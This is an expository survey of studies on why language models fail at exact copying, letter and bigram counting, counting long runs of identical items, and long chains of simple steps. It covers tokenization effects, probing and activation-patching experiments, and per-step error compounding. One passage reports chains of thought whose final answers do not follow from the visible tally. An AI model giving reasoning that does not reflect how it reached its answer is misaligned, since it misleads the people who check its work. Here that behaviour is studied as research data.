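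The comparison with Python code doesn't isolate the effect of plain language, because the code version left out the instructions about what to print. Those instructions may account for much of the difference. Plain language also didn't always help weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 18 of 30 problems on insertion sort, bubble sort and quicksort with the written steps, and 27 with the code.

The problems were also small, with nine or ten items for the simplest algorithms and five or fewer for many others. On four other algorithms that required heavy arithmetic, such as fitting a line to data, GPT-4 got nothing right. It followed the steps in order and in the right format, but it guessed the results of calculations it couldn't do and carried on with the wrong numbers.

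### Exact copying by current models

Recent work has focused on copying, which both sorting and duplicating require. *SortBench*'s already-sorted lists also test copying, and the best models from early 2025 reproduced these lists almost perfectly up to 256 items. Newer models still fail on longer or more repetitive inputs.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* includes a practical test in which the model converts 200 to 500 comma-separated measurements into a Python list. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of the lists, and their accuracy on longer inputs was often well below 50%. The measurements come from simulated physics experiments and were chosen to be repetitive (many follow regular waves), so ordinary data would probably be easier. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copied strings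 of random letters almost flawlessly, but the same models often wrote too much or too little when a letter repeated many times in a row.

The difference probably arises from how models work out which symbol to copy next. A model can keep track of its position, so that after writing 50 symbols it looks up the 51st. Or it can find where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the original and write whatever comes next. For example, a model copying "abxabyabz" that has written "abxab" and matches only the last two letters will find "ab" in three places, followed by x, y and z. Matching three letters would identify the right place here, but in very repetitive text even long passages recur.

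Random letters suit the matching method well. A random string of 4,000 letters from the full alphabet very probably has no repeated six-letter passage. In a random string of the same length but only two symbols, any given run of ten symbols occurs about four times.

Another experiment in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* supports this explanation. Its test strings repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 symbols, with some symbols changed at random. All three models copied the more repetitive strings less accurately. The attention patterns of small transformers trained only to copy showed a mixture of both methods.

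The same paper proves that a two-layer transformer can in principle copy by position, but training seems to favour matching, because the distance between a symbol and its copy changes with the length of the string. The proposed remedy is to number each token by its line and its place in the line. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, each symbol then has the same place number as its copy, whatever the string's length. One-layer models with this numbering, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer.

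Models make other errors when they copy ordinary documents. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and program code, as well as random sequences that looked like security keys. On average, the models copied 52% of the texts exactly. Some errors changed a single character, such as "IPv" to "Ipv" in the middle of a key. In others, the model stopped early or continued past the end of the passage.

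Contracts were hardest. The small models averaged 14% and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 56%. The models had to find the right clause and put it into a structured format, so these scores don't measure copying alone. After further training on such examples, the small models averaged 95%. They had probably been failing largely because they didn't know where the passage should begin and end or how to format it. Training can fix that without making them much better at copying.

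A long exact copy also requires a very low error rate. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training reduces a model's average error per token, which doesn't guarantee that a long output is entirely correct. If a model copied each item with 99.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a list of 4,000 items correctly less than 2% of the time.

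## Counting letters and bigrams when the model reads tokens

A wrong count is only a number, so its cause is harder to find than the cause of a badly sorted list. Counting letters adds another difficulty because the model doesn't receive letters separately.

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, uses a tokenizer (a program that cuts text into tokens) that splits "undeclared" into unde|cl|ared. The model receives three token numbers, which don't show the word's ten letters. It must have learned in training that the first token contains u, n, d and e, in that order.

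How much of this the model needs depends on what it has to count. Finding the length of the word requires only the length of each token (4 + 2 + 4). Counting a single letter requires the number of times it appears in each token. Counting a bigram also requires the order of the letters inside each token and the letters on either side of each boundary. Seven of the nine bigrams in "undeclared" lie inside a token, but "ec" and "la" cross a boundary. To find "ec", the model has to combine the last letter of "unde" with the first letter of "cl".

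Bigram count = matches inside tokens + matches across token boundaries

Models learn a lot about spelling, but they seem to know which letters a word contains better than where those letters are. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models were right 77.3% of the time about how often a letter occurs, 43.6% about the position of its first occurrence, and 32.4% about the position of its last. Small counts are easier to guess than positions, which may explain part of the gap. However, accuracy on positions also fell as the token containing the letter got longer. For letter counts, the number of tokens had an average correlation of only −0.05 with a correct answer, compared with −0.31 for the true count. Bigrams depend on the order of letters, so tokens probably affect bigram counting more than letter counting.

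### What counts as an occurrence

In a string of n letters, the count of the bigram xy is the number of positions i, from 1 to n − 1, where letter i is x and letter i + 1 is y. This definition includes overlapping matches, so "aaa" contains "aa" twice. Under the non-overlapping rule, the search continues after the end of each match, so "aaa" contains "aa" once. The two rules can give different counts only when both letters of the bigram are the same. A run of k identical letters contains k − 1 matches under the overlapping rule and k/2, rounded down, under the non-overlapping rule.

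Python's built-in str.count counts non-overlapping matches, so it returns 1 for "aa" in "aaa". If the task is to count overlapping matches, a grader that uses str.count will mark the correct answer, 2, as wrong. The mistake is easy to miss in strings drawn from the whole alphabet, where three identical letters in a row are rare. In long random strings of a's and b's, str.count finds only about two thirds of the overlapping occurrences of "aa".

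One problem in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, avoids the ambiguity. The problem, which *3LM* (2025) reprints with an Arabic translation, asks for a function that counts a substring and specifies that overlapping cases count. But a model can be told the rule and still not follow it. *HumanEvalComm* (2024) tests whether models ask for information missing from such problems. In one example, a model asked three questions and was told that overlapping cases count, but its code still counted only non-overlapping ones.

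The alphabet also determines how easy the count is to guess. A given bigram appears in less than 2% of random twelve-letter strings drawn from 26 letters, so a model that always answers 0 would be right more than 98% of the time. A random string of 20 a's and b's contains a given bigram 4.75 times on average, which makes guessing much harder.

### Published tests of letters and substrings

Tests of bigram counting seem to be rare. The closest is the Search task in ProcBench, the benchmark of written procedures. In this task, the model counts occurrences of a substring in a list of strings. Fujisawa and colleagues plot the results by task but don't discuss Search separately.

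In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) gave GPT-4o and eight smaller open models four kinds of question about English words. One kind was about substrings, but the models only had to say whether the substring was present.

| Question | GPT-4o | Eight open models | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many times does a letter occur? | 82.4% | 27.2% to 60.8% | About 78% or more (always "1") |
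| Is a substring present? | 87.4% | 50.3% to 73.0% | 50% (always "yes") |
| How many letters are in the word? | 92.0% | 26.0% to 74.6% | |
| How many different letters are in it? | 89.2% | 4.4% to 70.2% | |

Xu and Ma always asked about a letter that was in the word, and it occurred 1.22 times on average, so the correct answer must have been 1 in at least about 78% of cases. All eight open models did worse than a program that always answers "1". The models must often have given another number for a letter that occurs once, as Llama 3 did when it counted two a's in "confusable". People mostly ask how many times a letter occurs when it is repeated, so the models may have learned to expect a larger number.

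Xu and Ma then tested whether tokens cause the errors. They put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, and in another experiment they forced the tokenizer to give each letter its own token. Neither change helped consistently, and some models got worse, so Xu and Ma reject the token explanation. Their results don't justify that conclusion, because models rarely see ordinary words split into single-letter tokens in training, and the unfamiliar input may have cancelled out any benefit. Uzan and Pinter make a similar objection to experiments that add characters to a word, because doing so also makes the input longer.

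A chain of thought helped much more, bringing GPT-4o close to 100% on all four questions. In one example, Llama 3 answered immediately that "Elvp" is part of "Elvis", but answered that it is not after writing out the letters of both. Rewording the question also had large effects. Across six prompts, accuracy on letter counts ranged from 82.4% to 93.4% for GPT-4o and from 22.4% to 55.4% for Llama 3.

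Training Llama 3 on one kind of question didn't teach it to handle letters in general. After it was trained on 10,000 letter-count examples, its accuracy on letter counts rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting different letters fell from 57.8% to 35.0%.

### English words and random strings

SyntaxBench allows a better comparison because it pairs English words with random strings of the same length. Larni and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks. In five of them, the models had to count the letters in a string, check whether it contains a given letter, check whether it is a palindrome, find the longest of several strings, and calculate the edit distance between two strings (the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other). The sixth task, extracting text by character position, used long documents that weren't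 matched in length.

When the models counted all the letters in an English word without a chain of thought or worked examples, their accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. In thinking mode, where the model writes a chain of thought, accuracy fell from 100% to 75%, though the two modes were tested on partly different sets of models. The 97.7% is based on only 44 answers, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

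Words with more tokens are also longer, so the drop doesn't show that splitting a word into more tokens makes its letters harder to count. The models did best on one-token words, even though none of the letters appear separately in the input. The models may have learned the length of each common word. For a word with several tokens, a model has to add up the lengths of the tokens. Gemma 4 counted 11 letters in "undeclared" instead of 10, and 14 in "verisimilarly" (ver|isim|ilarly) instead of 13.

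The random strings provide better evidence because their lengths match those of the words. English words had about 3.2 letters per token and random strings 1.9, so the random strings had more tokens, but they were still usually easier. Larni and colleagues compared the two kinds of input in 197 combinations of model, task and prompt. They found a statistically significant difference in 25, and random strings were easier in 23 of these. For instance, when counting letters after four worked examples, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 got 97% of random strings right and 79% of English words.

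Larni and colleagues conclude that long tokens hide the letters of English words. This is plausible, but words are also more familiar to a model than random strings. A model may answer from a general impression of a word it has often seen, while with a random string it can rely only on the letters. Putting spaces between the letters of both would help separate these explanations, because if the words were still harder, tokens could not be the whole cause.

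Thinking mode had mixed effects. The table shows the share of strings that Qwen3.6-27B correctly classified as palindromes or non-palindromes.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples but hurt when it had some. The examples contained only answers, which may have led the model to reason less carefully. With four examples, the additional errors with thinking were all on real palindromes, of which the model recognised 77% with thinking and 91% without. Gemma 4 did almost equally well in both modes on the easier tasks. Larni and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1's high scores as a case where reasoning helps, but its "non-thinking" setting didn't turn reasoning off, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

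In the position task, GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had the best accuracy with four worked examples, the 6.75% mentioned earlier. It got 7.4% right without examples. No other model got more than 0.5% right with four examples. Part of the difficulty may be the limit on output, which was 8,192 tokens in thinking mode. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters and the random ones 3,593. Writing out every character with its position takes at least two tokens per character, so a careful count would have used much or all of that limit.

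### Splitting the same string differently

The most direct test of the token explanation keeps the letters and their order the same and changes only how the tokenizer splits them. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this by presenting random strings made up of two different letters in four formats: without separators, with spaces between the letters, with commas and spaces, and with extra separators that make each letter its own token. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini correctly counted the a's in strings of a's and b's. Each figure is based on 1,000 strings.

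| Format | 10–20 letters, answer only | 10–20 letters, chain of thought | 30–40 letters, answer only | 30–40 letters, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separators | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Each letter its own token | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, separating the letters raised accuracy by 54 points with a chain of thought, but by less than 4 points without one. Separating the letters therefore helps most when the model goes through them one at a time. This may partly explain why Xu and Ma found no benefit, since they changed the tokens without asking for step-by-step reasoning. It can't be the whole explanation, because separators also helped GPT-4o mini on the shorter strings when it gave only an answer.

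Without separators, a chain of thought made results on longer strings worse. To count letter by letter, the model first has to spell out its tokens, and it can lose letters when it does. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives an example with the 20-letter string "bbaabbbabbbbbaaabbbb". The model numbered the letters as it wrote them, but reached the end at number 18. It wrote only two of the three a's in the last group of a's, so it counted five a's instead of six. It increased the counter correctly every time it wrote an a, so the mistake was in the spelling.

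The errors also changed with the format. Without separators, GPT-4o mini's wrong answers were always too low, and often zero. When each letter was its own token, they were mostly too low by one to three.

Even with the letters separated, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% on strings of about 15 letters to 56.1% on strings of about 35. If each letter carried the same small risk of error, it would have fallen only to about 93%. Accuracy also depended on which letter the model counted. On the longer strings, with a chain of thought and each letter its own token, it counted b's correctly 70.8% of the time, 15 points above its accuracy on a's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that letters rarer in English are easier to count. But in the same test, accuracy was only 4 points higher for z than for e, although their frequencies differ far more than those of a and b, so frequency can explain only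 part of the differences in accuracy.

For sorting and reversing, Zhang and colleagues compared a plain string with a list of separate items. They used both a free chain of thought and prescribed steps like those in the sorting experiments described earlier. These are GPT-4o mini's scores on inputs of 10 to 15 symbols.

| Task | String, free chain | List, free chain | String, prescribed steps | List, prescribed steps |
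|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters | 3.3% | 8.7% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| Sorting digits | 7.9% | 33.0% | 15.6% | 34.6% |
| Reversing random strings | 8.6% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 56.9% |

The list format helped a lot with reversing and with sorting digits, but hardly at all with sorting letters. GPT-4o mini sorted at most 12.6% of these letter lists correctly even when the letters were separate, so tokenization can't be its main difficulty with sorting letters. Digits may be easier to sort because there are only ten of them.

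### Separating token problems from counting problems

Of the possible causes of a miscount described earlier, only misreading the string has to do with tokens. The model may fail to recover the letters, or recover them and then drop some while writing them out. Either way, it may have understood the instruction correctly.

An evaluator can ask the model to write the string with separators before it counts. A program can then check the spelling and the count separately. If the spelling is right and the count is wrong, the model had the letters it needed but made an error in counting them.

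Putting separators in the question makes the letters visible from the start, but it can change the correct answer. "Banana" contains "an" twice, whereas "b a n a n a" doesn't contain it if the spaces count as characters, so str.count returns 0. The instruction therefore has to ask how often the letter a comes directly before the letter n, ignoring the spaces. Changing only the separator can also shift severalfold how far a model counts identical items, as Dai and Fan (2026) found in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*.

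Replacing the letters with short words that are each a single token keeps the bigram counting rule but removes the need to know how a token is spelled. For example, the model might have to count how often "lamp" comes directly before "door" in "lamp door lamp lamp door" (twice). If it succeeds here but fails on the equivalent string of letters, tokenization is a likely cause of the failure.

Models can also miscount items that are each a single token. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), three of five small models miscounted ten repeated single-token items separated by spaces. Two of those three counted correctly when commas separated the items.

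Extra tokens don't always make counting harder. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026), all seven models were better at counting the items in a list when the items were random strings than when they were common words, although the strings took about four times as many tokens. Counting whole items doesn't require knowing the letters inside them, so this result is compatible with tokens causing errors in letter and bigram counts.

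## Counting identical items until the model loses count

To count the a's in a mixed string, a model has to find them and keep a tally. *Language models fail at extended rule following* (Dai and Fan, 2026) nearly removes the first step by making every item the same. The prompt asks how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a", and the model must answer with one whole number. It doesn't need to spell a word, skip any items or know any facts, and only the length of the sequence changes between questions.

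The latest version of the study covers 205 models. Dai and Fan tested 91 of them twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, for a total of 296 measurements. The models had no tools. Each measurement starts with a single item and lengthens the sequence until the model is clearly wrong more often than right.

### Fitting the capacity to the whole record

The length at which a model makes its first error is a poor measure of how far it can count, because models also make isolated mistakes. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model gave at least one exact answer at a longer length than that of its first error. The first error also tends to occur at a shorter length when the evaluator tests more lengths, since each question is another chance to make a mistake.

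Dai and Fan therefore use the whole record of right and wrong answers, and define the counting capacity as the length that best divides it into a part where the model is mostly right and a part where it is mostly wrong. For each possible dividing point, they calculate the share of right answers before it (p₁) and after it (p₂), and then how probable the record would be if p₁ and p₂ were the model's true accuracies. Among the points where p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it, they choose the one that makes the record most probable.

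Suppose a model is right at lengths 1 to 5, wrong at 6, right at 7 and 8, and wrong from 9 to 12.

| Dividing point | Right answers before it | Right answers after it | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 1.5% |
| After 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4.9% |

The capacity is 8, and the error at 6 counts as a slip. The one-half rule matters because a long record can also contain a small but statistically significant drop, say from 100% to 95%, and a model that is right 95% of the time hasn't lost count.

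An approximate answer is marked wrong, so a model can't reach a high capacity by estimating. If it guessed among four numbers close to the true count, it would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

A single measurement is still imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a capacity of 320 in the main test and between 370 and 424 in five reruns. Dai and Fan don't interpret differences of 20% to 30% between models. But a model's capacity and its particular wrong answers are together distinctive enough to identify it. When Dai and Fan tested eight of the Claude names that a reseller offered, all eight had capacities of 460 to 480 and gave nearly identical answers, although the genuine models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The reseller's operator confirmed that requests to the Claude names all went to a single model.

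### Where models lose count

The median capacity was 50. The lowest was 2, for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
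| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

Counting capacity has grown much more slowly than the amount of text a model can read at once. Between models released in 2024 and 2026, the median capacity rose from 27 to 56, while the median reading limit rose from 128,000 tokens to 1 million. Some newer models also have a much lower capacity than their predecessors. For example, Claude Opus fell from about 620 in version 4.6 to about 157 in version 4.7.

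In the nine models for which Dai and Fan could measure the drop, accuracy fell suddenly, from 80% to 20% over a median range of 26 items, about a tenth of the capacity. Occasional slips can't be the main reason that models lose count, because they would make accuracy fall much more gradually. If every item carried the same small, independent risk of a slip, a model with a capacity of 100 would fall to 80% accuracy at about 32 items and to 20% at about 232.

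Many of the wrong answers are round numbers, as in the counting experiments of McCoy and colleagues, and others miss by a round amount. When there were more items than it could count reliably, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 wrong answers. The last digit was nearly always right, as if the model had counted in blocks and skipped one. It made the same error when it had to write the number in words or as separate digits, so the error doesn't come from writing the final answer. But Gemini reasoned before answering, and the mistake may have happened there.

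Capacity also depends on the symbol and on what separates the items.

| Model | "a", commas | Chinese character 汉, commas | "a", spaces | "a", section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 84 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |

If a model counted all symbols by the same procedure, its capacity would be the same in every column. The number of tokens explains almost none of the variation within a model. The ranking of models is more stable than their capacities. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for about 77% of the variation. Capacities are therefore useful for comparing models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity of 370 applies only to a's separated by commas.

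The ability to count identical items doesn't carry over to mixed sequences either. Six open models correctly counted one item scattered among others only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well when all the items were identical.

### Why written notes don't help

Reasoning models can write down intermediate results, which should help them keep a tally. Dai and Fan tested this in 77 models for which they could confirm that the reasoning setting took effect. The median change in capacity was zero, and half of the models changed by between −3 and +7 items. A few changed a lot, including several DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning and about 70 or more with it. In 16 of the 77 models, the reasoning run ended because the model used up its output allowance. With four times the allowance for those 16, the median change across all 77 was still only one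 item.

The likely explanation is that the model can't match its notes to particular items when the items are identical. A model counting "pear, fig, kiwi" can write "1 pear, 2 fig, 3 kiwi" and match each note to a word in the prompt. A model counting a's can write "57 a", but nothing in the prompt shows which "a" is the 57th. It would already need the total to determine whether to write "58 a" or stop.

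The explanation predicts that the same models should do much better on long tasks whose steps are distinguishable. Dai and Fan tested three models on such tasks, and the prediction held. Claude Sonnet 5, which lost count at 89 identical items, could follow a chain of about 300 links through a shuffled list in which each word points to another. It also tracked a four-state machine through 320 inputs with 88% accuracy. In another experiment, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that 12 of 13 models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6, while their counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. The 4.6 is rough because most of the reasoning runs ended without a clear limit.

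Ait Hou and colleagues provide similar evidence from lists of different words. Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B often miscounted lists of 10 to 15 words when they answered immediately, but were right at least 97% of the time when they wrote out and numbered the items first. This is a weaker test of the explanation because the lists were short.

With help from a language model, Dai and Fan classified 697 chains of thought on identical items that ended in a wrong answer. In 434 of them, the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In 125, the model wrote out its own numbered sequence and stopped at a round total. In one of these, the model counted to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a "simulation" and that it still had to count the actual string.

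Correct answers could be just as unconnected to the model's tally. A model with a capacity of 132 gave up its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was correct. The 198 can't have come from a tally that stopped at 93, though the visible text may leave out part of the work, because some companies show only a summary of the reasoning.

### A separate limit on copying

A model with access to code could avoid counting by passing the sequence to a program, but in most cases it would have to retype the sequence first. Dai and Fan tested this retyping by giving two models a tool that records a sequence and telling them to pass the items on unchanged.

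| Model | Counting capacity | Copying limit | Errors beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 420 | Copies 50 to 200 items too short |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 448 | Copies up to 475 items too long |

Claude could copy five times as many items as it could count, so its counting failures at 100 items don't happen because it can't reproduce the sequence. Copying is probably easier because the model can look back at the original before writing each item. It still has to decide when to stop, which is hard when every item looks the same. Guo and colleagues found the same kind of error on strings with long runs of one letter.

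Above about 450 items, either model would pass the wrong sequence to a program, which would then accurately count that sequence instead of the original. Letting the program read the stored input directly avoids this problem.

### What the revision withdrew

The first version of the study, from May 2026, drew the much broader conclusion that no model can reliably carry out simple learned rules. Dai and Fan argued that a model counts with a limited set of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers. When the states run out, they wrote, "the illusion of rule following disappears" and the model guesses. A second version kept the same 126 model variants, changed the title to *Language models fail at extended rule following*, and argued that reliable agents need fundamentally new model designs.

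The latest version, titled *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, covers 205 models and drops both conclusions. It states that the experiments have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long work by AI agents. It no longer infers, from models losing count of identical items, that they can't follow rules for long.

That step was weak from the start, because a person who silently counts marbles and loses track at 300 when their memory gives out was still following the rule up to that point. The May version also accepted approximate counts. It tested 16 lengths within 20% of a target and rated the model as reliable if its average error was below 5% of the target. A model that was off by two on every sequence of about 100 items would have passed, so those capacities weren't limits on exact counting.

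The revision removes the earlier claims without discussing them, but its new experiments contradict them. The most direct evidence comes from the tasks with distinguishable steps, where models that lose count at about 100 items follow other simple rules for hundreds of steps. Failure at counting must therefore have a narrower cause than a general inability to repeat a rule.

The revision also weakened a second claim. In May, Dai and Fan had GPT-5.4 mini count while it answered a reasoning or coding question. It counted worse than in the control conditions, and they concluded that counting and complex problem solving compete for the same limited resource. For the revision, they gave two other models various second tasks and repeated the main conditions five times. In one early run, Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity was 36% lower when it also had to apply a rule to a row of digits. In the five repeats,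 its average capacity was 8% higher with that task than without it. The only clear effect was that following a chain of links reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third. Counting and other tasks may still share a resource, but one clear effect in one model is weak evidence for it.

Dai and Fan still suspect that counting measures a broader ability to keep track of a changing quantity without writing it down, which they call task modeling. They now present this idea as a hypothesis, based partly on a correlation with other benchmarks.

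### Different models, different mistakes

If models lost count for one shared reason, their wrong answers should look alike. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this by giving the same 1,300 prompts to seven openly available models. The task in each prompt was to count the items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. The items were common English words, rare words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings. There were 20 lists for each combination of length and item type.

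On lists of ten to fifteen common words, Qwen 2.5 32B counted even-length lists more accurately than odd-length ones. It counted all 20 lists of ten words correctly, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. It was right on 75% of the lists of twelve, 25% of those of thirteen, 85% of those of fourteen, and none of those of fifteen. The difficulty of longer lists therefore cannot fully explain its errors.

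The first column of figures below is accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15. The other two columns cover only lists of common words.

| Model | Even minus odd | Wrong answers that were too low | True count recovered by a probe when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +40 points | 46% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | +39 points | 92% | 93% |
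| Qwen 2.5 14B | +36 points | 75% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 points | 94% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +10 points | 11% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 points | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 points | 99% | 96% |

When the correct count was odd, Qwen and Gemma often answered with a nearby even number. OLMo often gave one of a few mid-range numbers, especially 11, and Llama nearly always undercounted. Models from the same family could also differ: the smaller Gemma 2 9B gave the same number for most of the longer lists, so it happened to be right at some odd lengths.

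The preference for even numbers persisted when Ait Hou and colleagues retested Qwen and Gemma models with the question reworded. Qwen models already had it before instruction tuning. Tuning strengthened it, widening the 32-billion-parameter model's gap between even and odd lengths on common words from 47 to 77 points. The origin of the preference is unknown.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

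The last column of the table comes from a linear probe, a formula that estimates the count from a model's internal activity just before it answers. Ait Hou and colleagues fitted a probe to each model on 520 lists of common words, then tested it on lists they had not used for fitting. When the model's own answer was wrong, the probe still gave the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. With the labels shuffled, it was right only about 7% of the time, so it wasn't just memorising.

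A probe can show that the model's activity contains information about the count, but not that the model uses that information or has even counted. The common words were typically one token each, at least for Qwen, so adding words to the list lengthened the prompt by the same number of tokens, and the formula may have partly measured prompt length. A version fitted to Qwen's activity on lists of up to ten items also predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15, so it wasn't a general measure of quantity.

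Dai and Fan separated count from length by scattering one item among others. Their probes could read the two independently, but recovered the exact count only 19% to 29% of the time and came within one of it 43% to 86% of the time. These were different models doing a harder task, so the result doesn't contradict the 85% to 96%, but it suggests that those higher figures depend on lists where count and length rise together.

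To find out whether a model uses a quantity, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Dai and Fan did this in six open models. At the point just before the answer, they altered only the part of the activity from which their probe read the count. The answers almost never changed, even though the probe read the count there very accurately. When they instead replaced all of the last layer's activity at that point with activity from a sequence of another length, every model gave the other sequence's answer. The probe had found a quantity that tracks the count but that the models don't use at that point.

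Changes made earlier in the computation had more effect. Dai and Fan shifted the running count at every item position in the middle layers, as if the model had already seen a few more or fewer items. In three of the six models, the answer moved in the same direction, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item of shift. In the other three, it didn't move. Those models may carry the count in untested layers or in some other form.

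The clearest evidence that models keep a running count comes from an experiment in which Dai and Fan copied the activity at the last 8 to 12 items of a longer sequence into a shorter one, without changing the text, and then added more items. If the sequences have 30 and 20 items and five are added to the shorter one, a model that continues from the copied state should answer 35, while one that goes back to the text should answer 25. The answer exactly matched the prediction from the copied state in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B, and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Control edits that copied in activity with the same count changed nothing. At least in these models, and within their capacity, each new item updates a count that the model carries forward, which is hard to reconcile with the May description of rule following as an illusion.

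Ait Hou and colleagues tested whether models that make the same mistake make it for the same reason. In one late layer, they reversed and halved the output of a component that seemed to push Qwen toward the wrong number. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B. The shared preference for even numbers therefore probably has different causes in Qwen and Gemma.

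Even for Qwen, the repair spoiled more answers (182) than it corrected (84). Pushing the activity toward the average for the right count fixed more of the errors, including 28% of Gemma's. But a similar push cut Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on a sample of lists it had counted correctly. If the model had already computed the correct count and merely failed to report it, a fix should not do this much damage.

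Models do seem to lose the exact count on long sequences of identical items. In May, Dai and Fan reported that the count could no longer be read from Gemma 3 27B's internal states at the length where the model began to fail, and they took this to mean that it had run out of those states. The six models in the revision lost the count more gradually. Just beyond capacity, the early layers of most of them still responded to additional items, though more weakly, while the count read from the last layer started to fall. The probes could still recover a rough count at those lengths, but they gave the exact number at most 11% of the time.

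## Long runs of simple steps: running sums and the Tower of Hanoi

The models that Dai and Fan tested often lost count of identical items at around 100, but some could follow other simple rules for hundreds of steps. How far a model gets on such a task depends on its error rate per step, and tiny differences in that rate lead to large differences in how many steps it completes before making a mistake.

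### From one step to a long run

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p. It completes two steps with probability p × p, and t steps with probability pᵗ. To find the length H that a model completes with probability s, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set p to the power of H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
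|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of the run a model can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete runs ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on short tasks while the length of the tasks that models can complete grows exponentially.

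The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never corrects itself, so one mistake ruins the run. A model that corrects its mistakes gets further than the formula predicts, and one that becomes less accurate during the run gets less far.

Some evidence supports the second assumption. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, the study of written arithmetic procedures, compared the accuracy of models' first answers with their accuracy when a correct answer later in the output also counted. The difference was only about 0.03 percentage points on average. But this measures only whether models correct an answer they have already given. They may still catch slips while working towards it.

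### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

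They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake then fell quickly. Even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, it fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95%. Larger models got considerably further than smaller ones, even though the task doesn't require the extra knowledge that larger models have.

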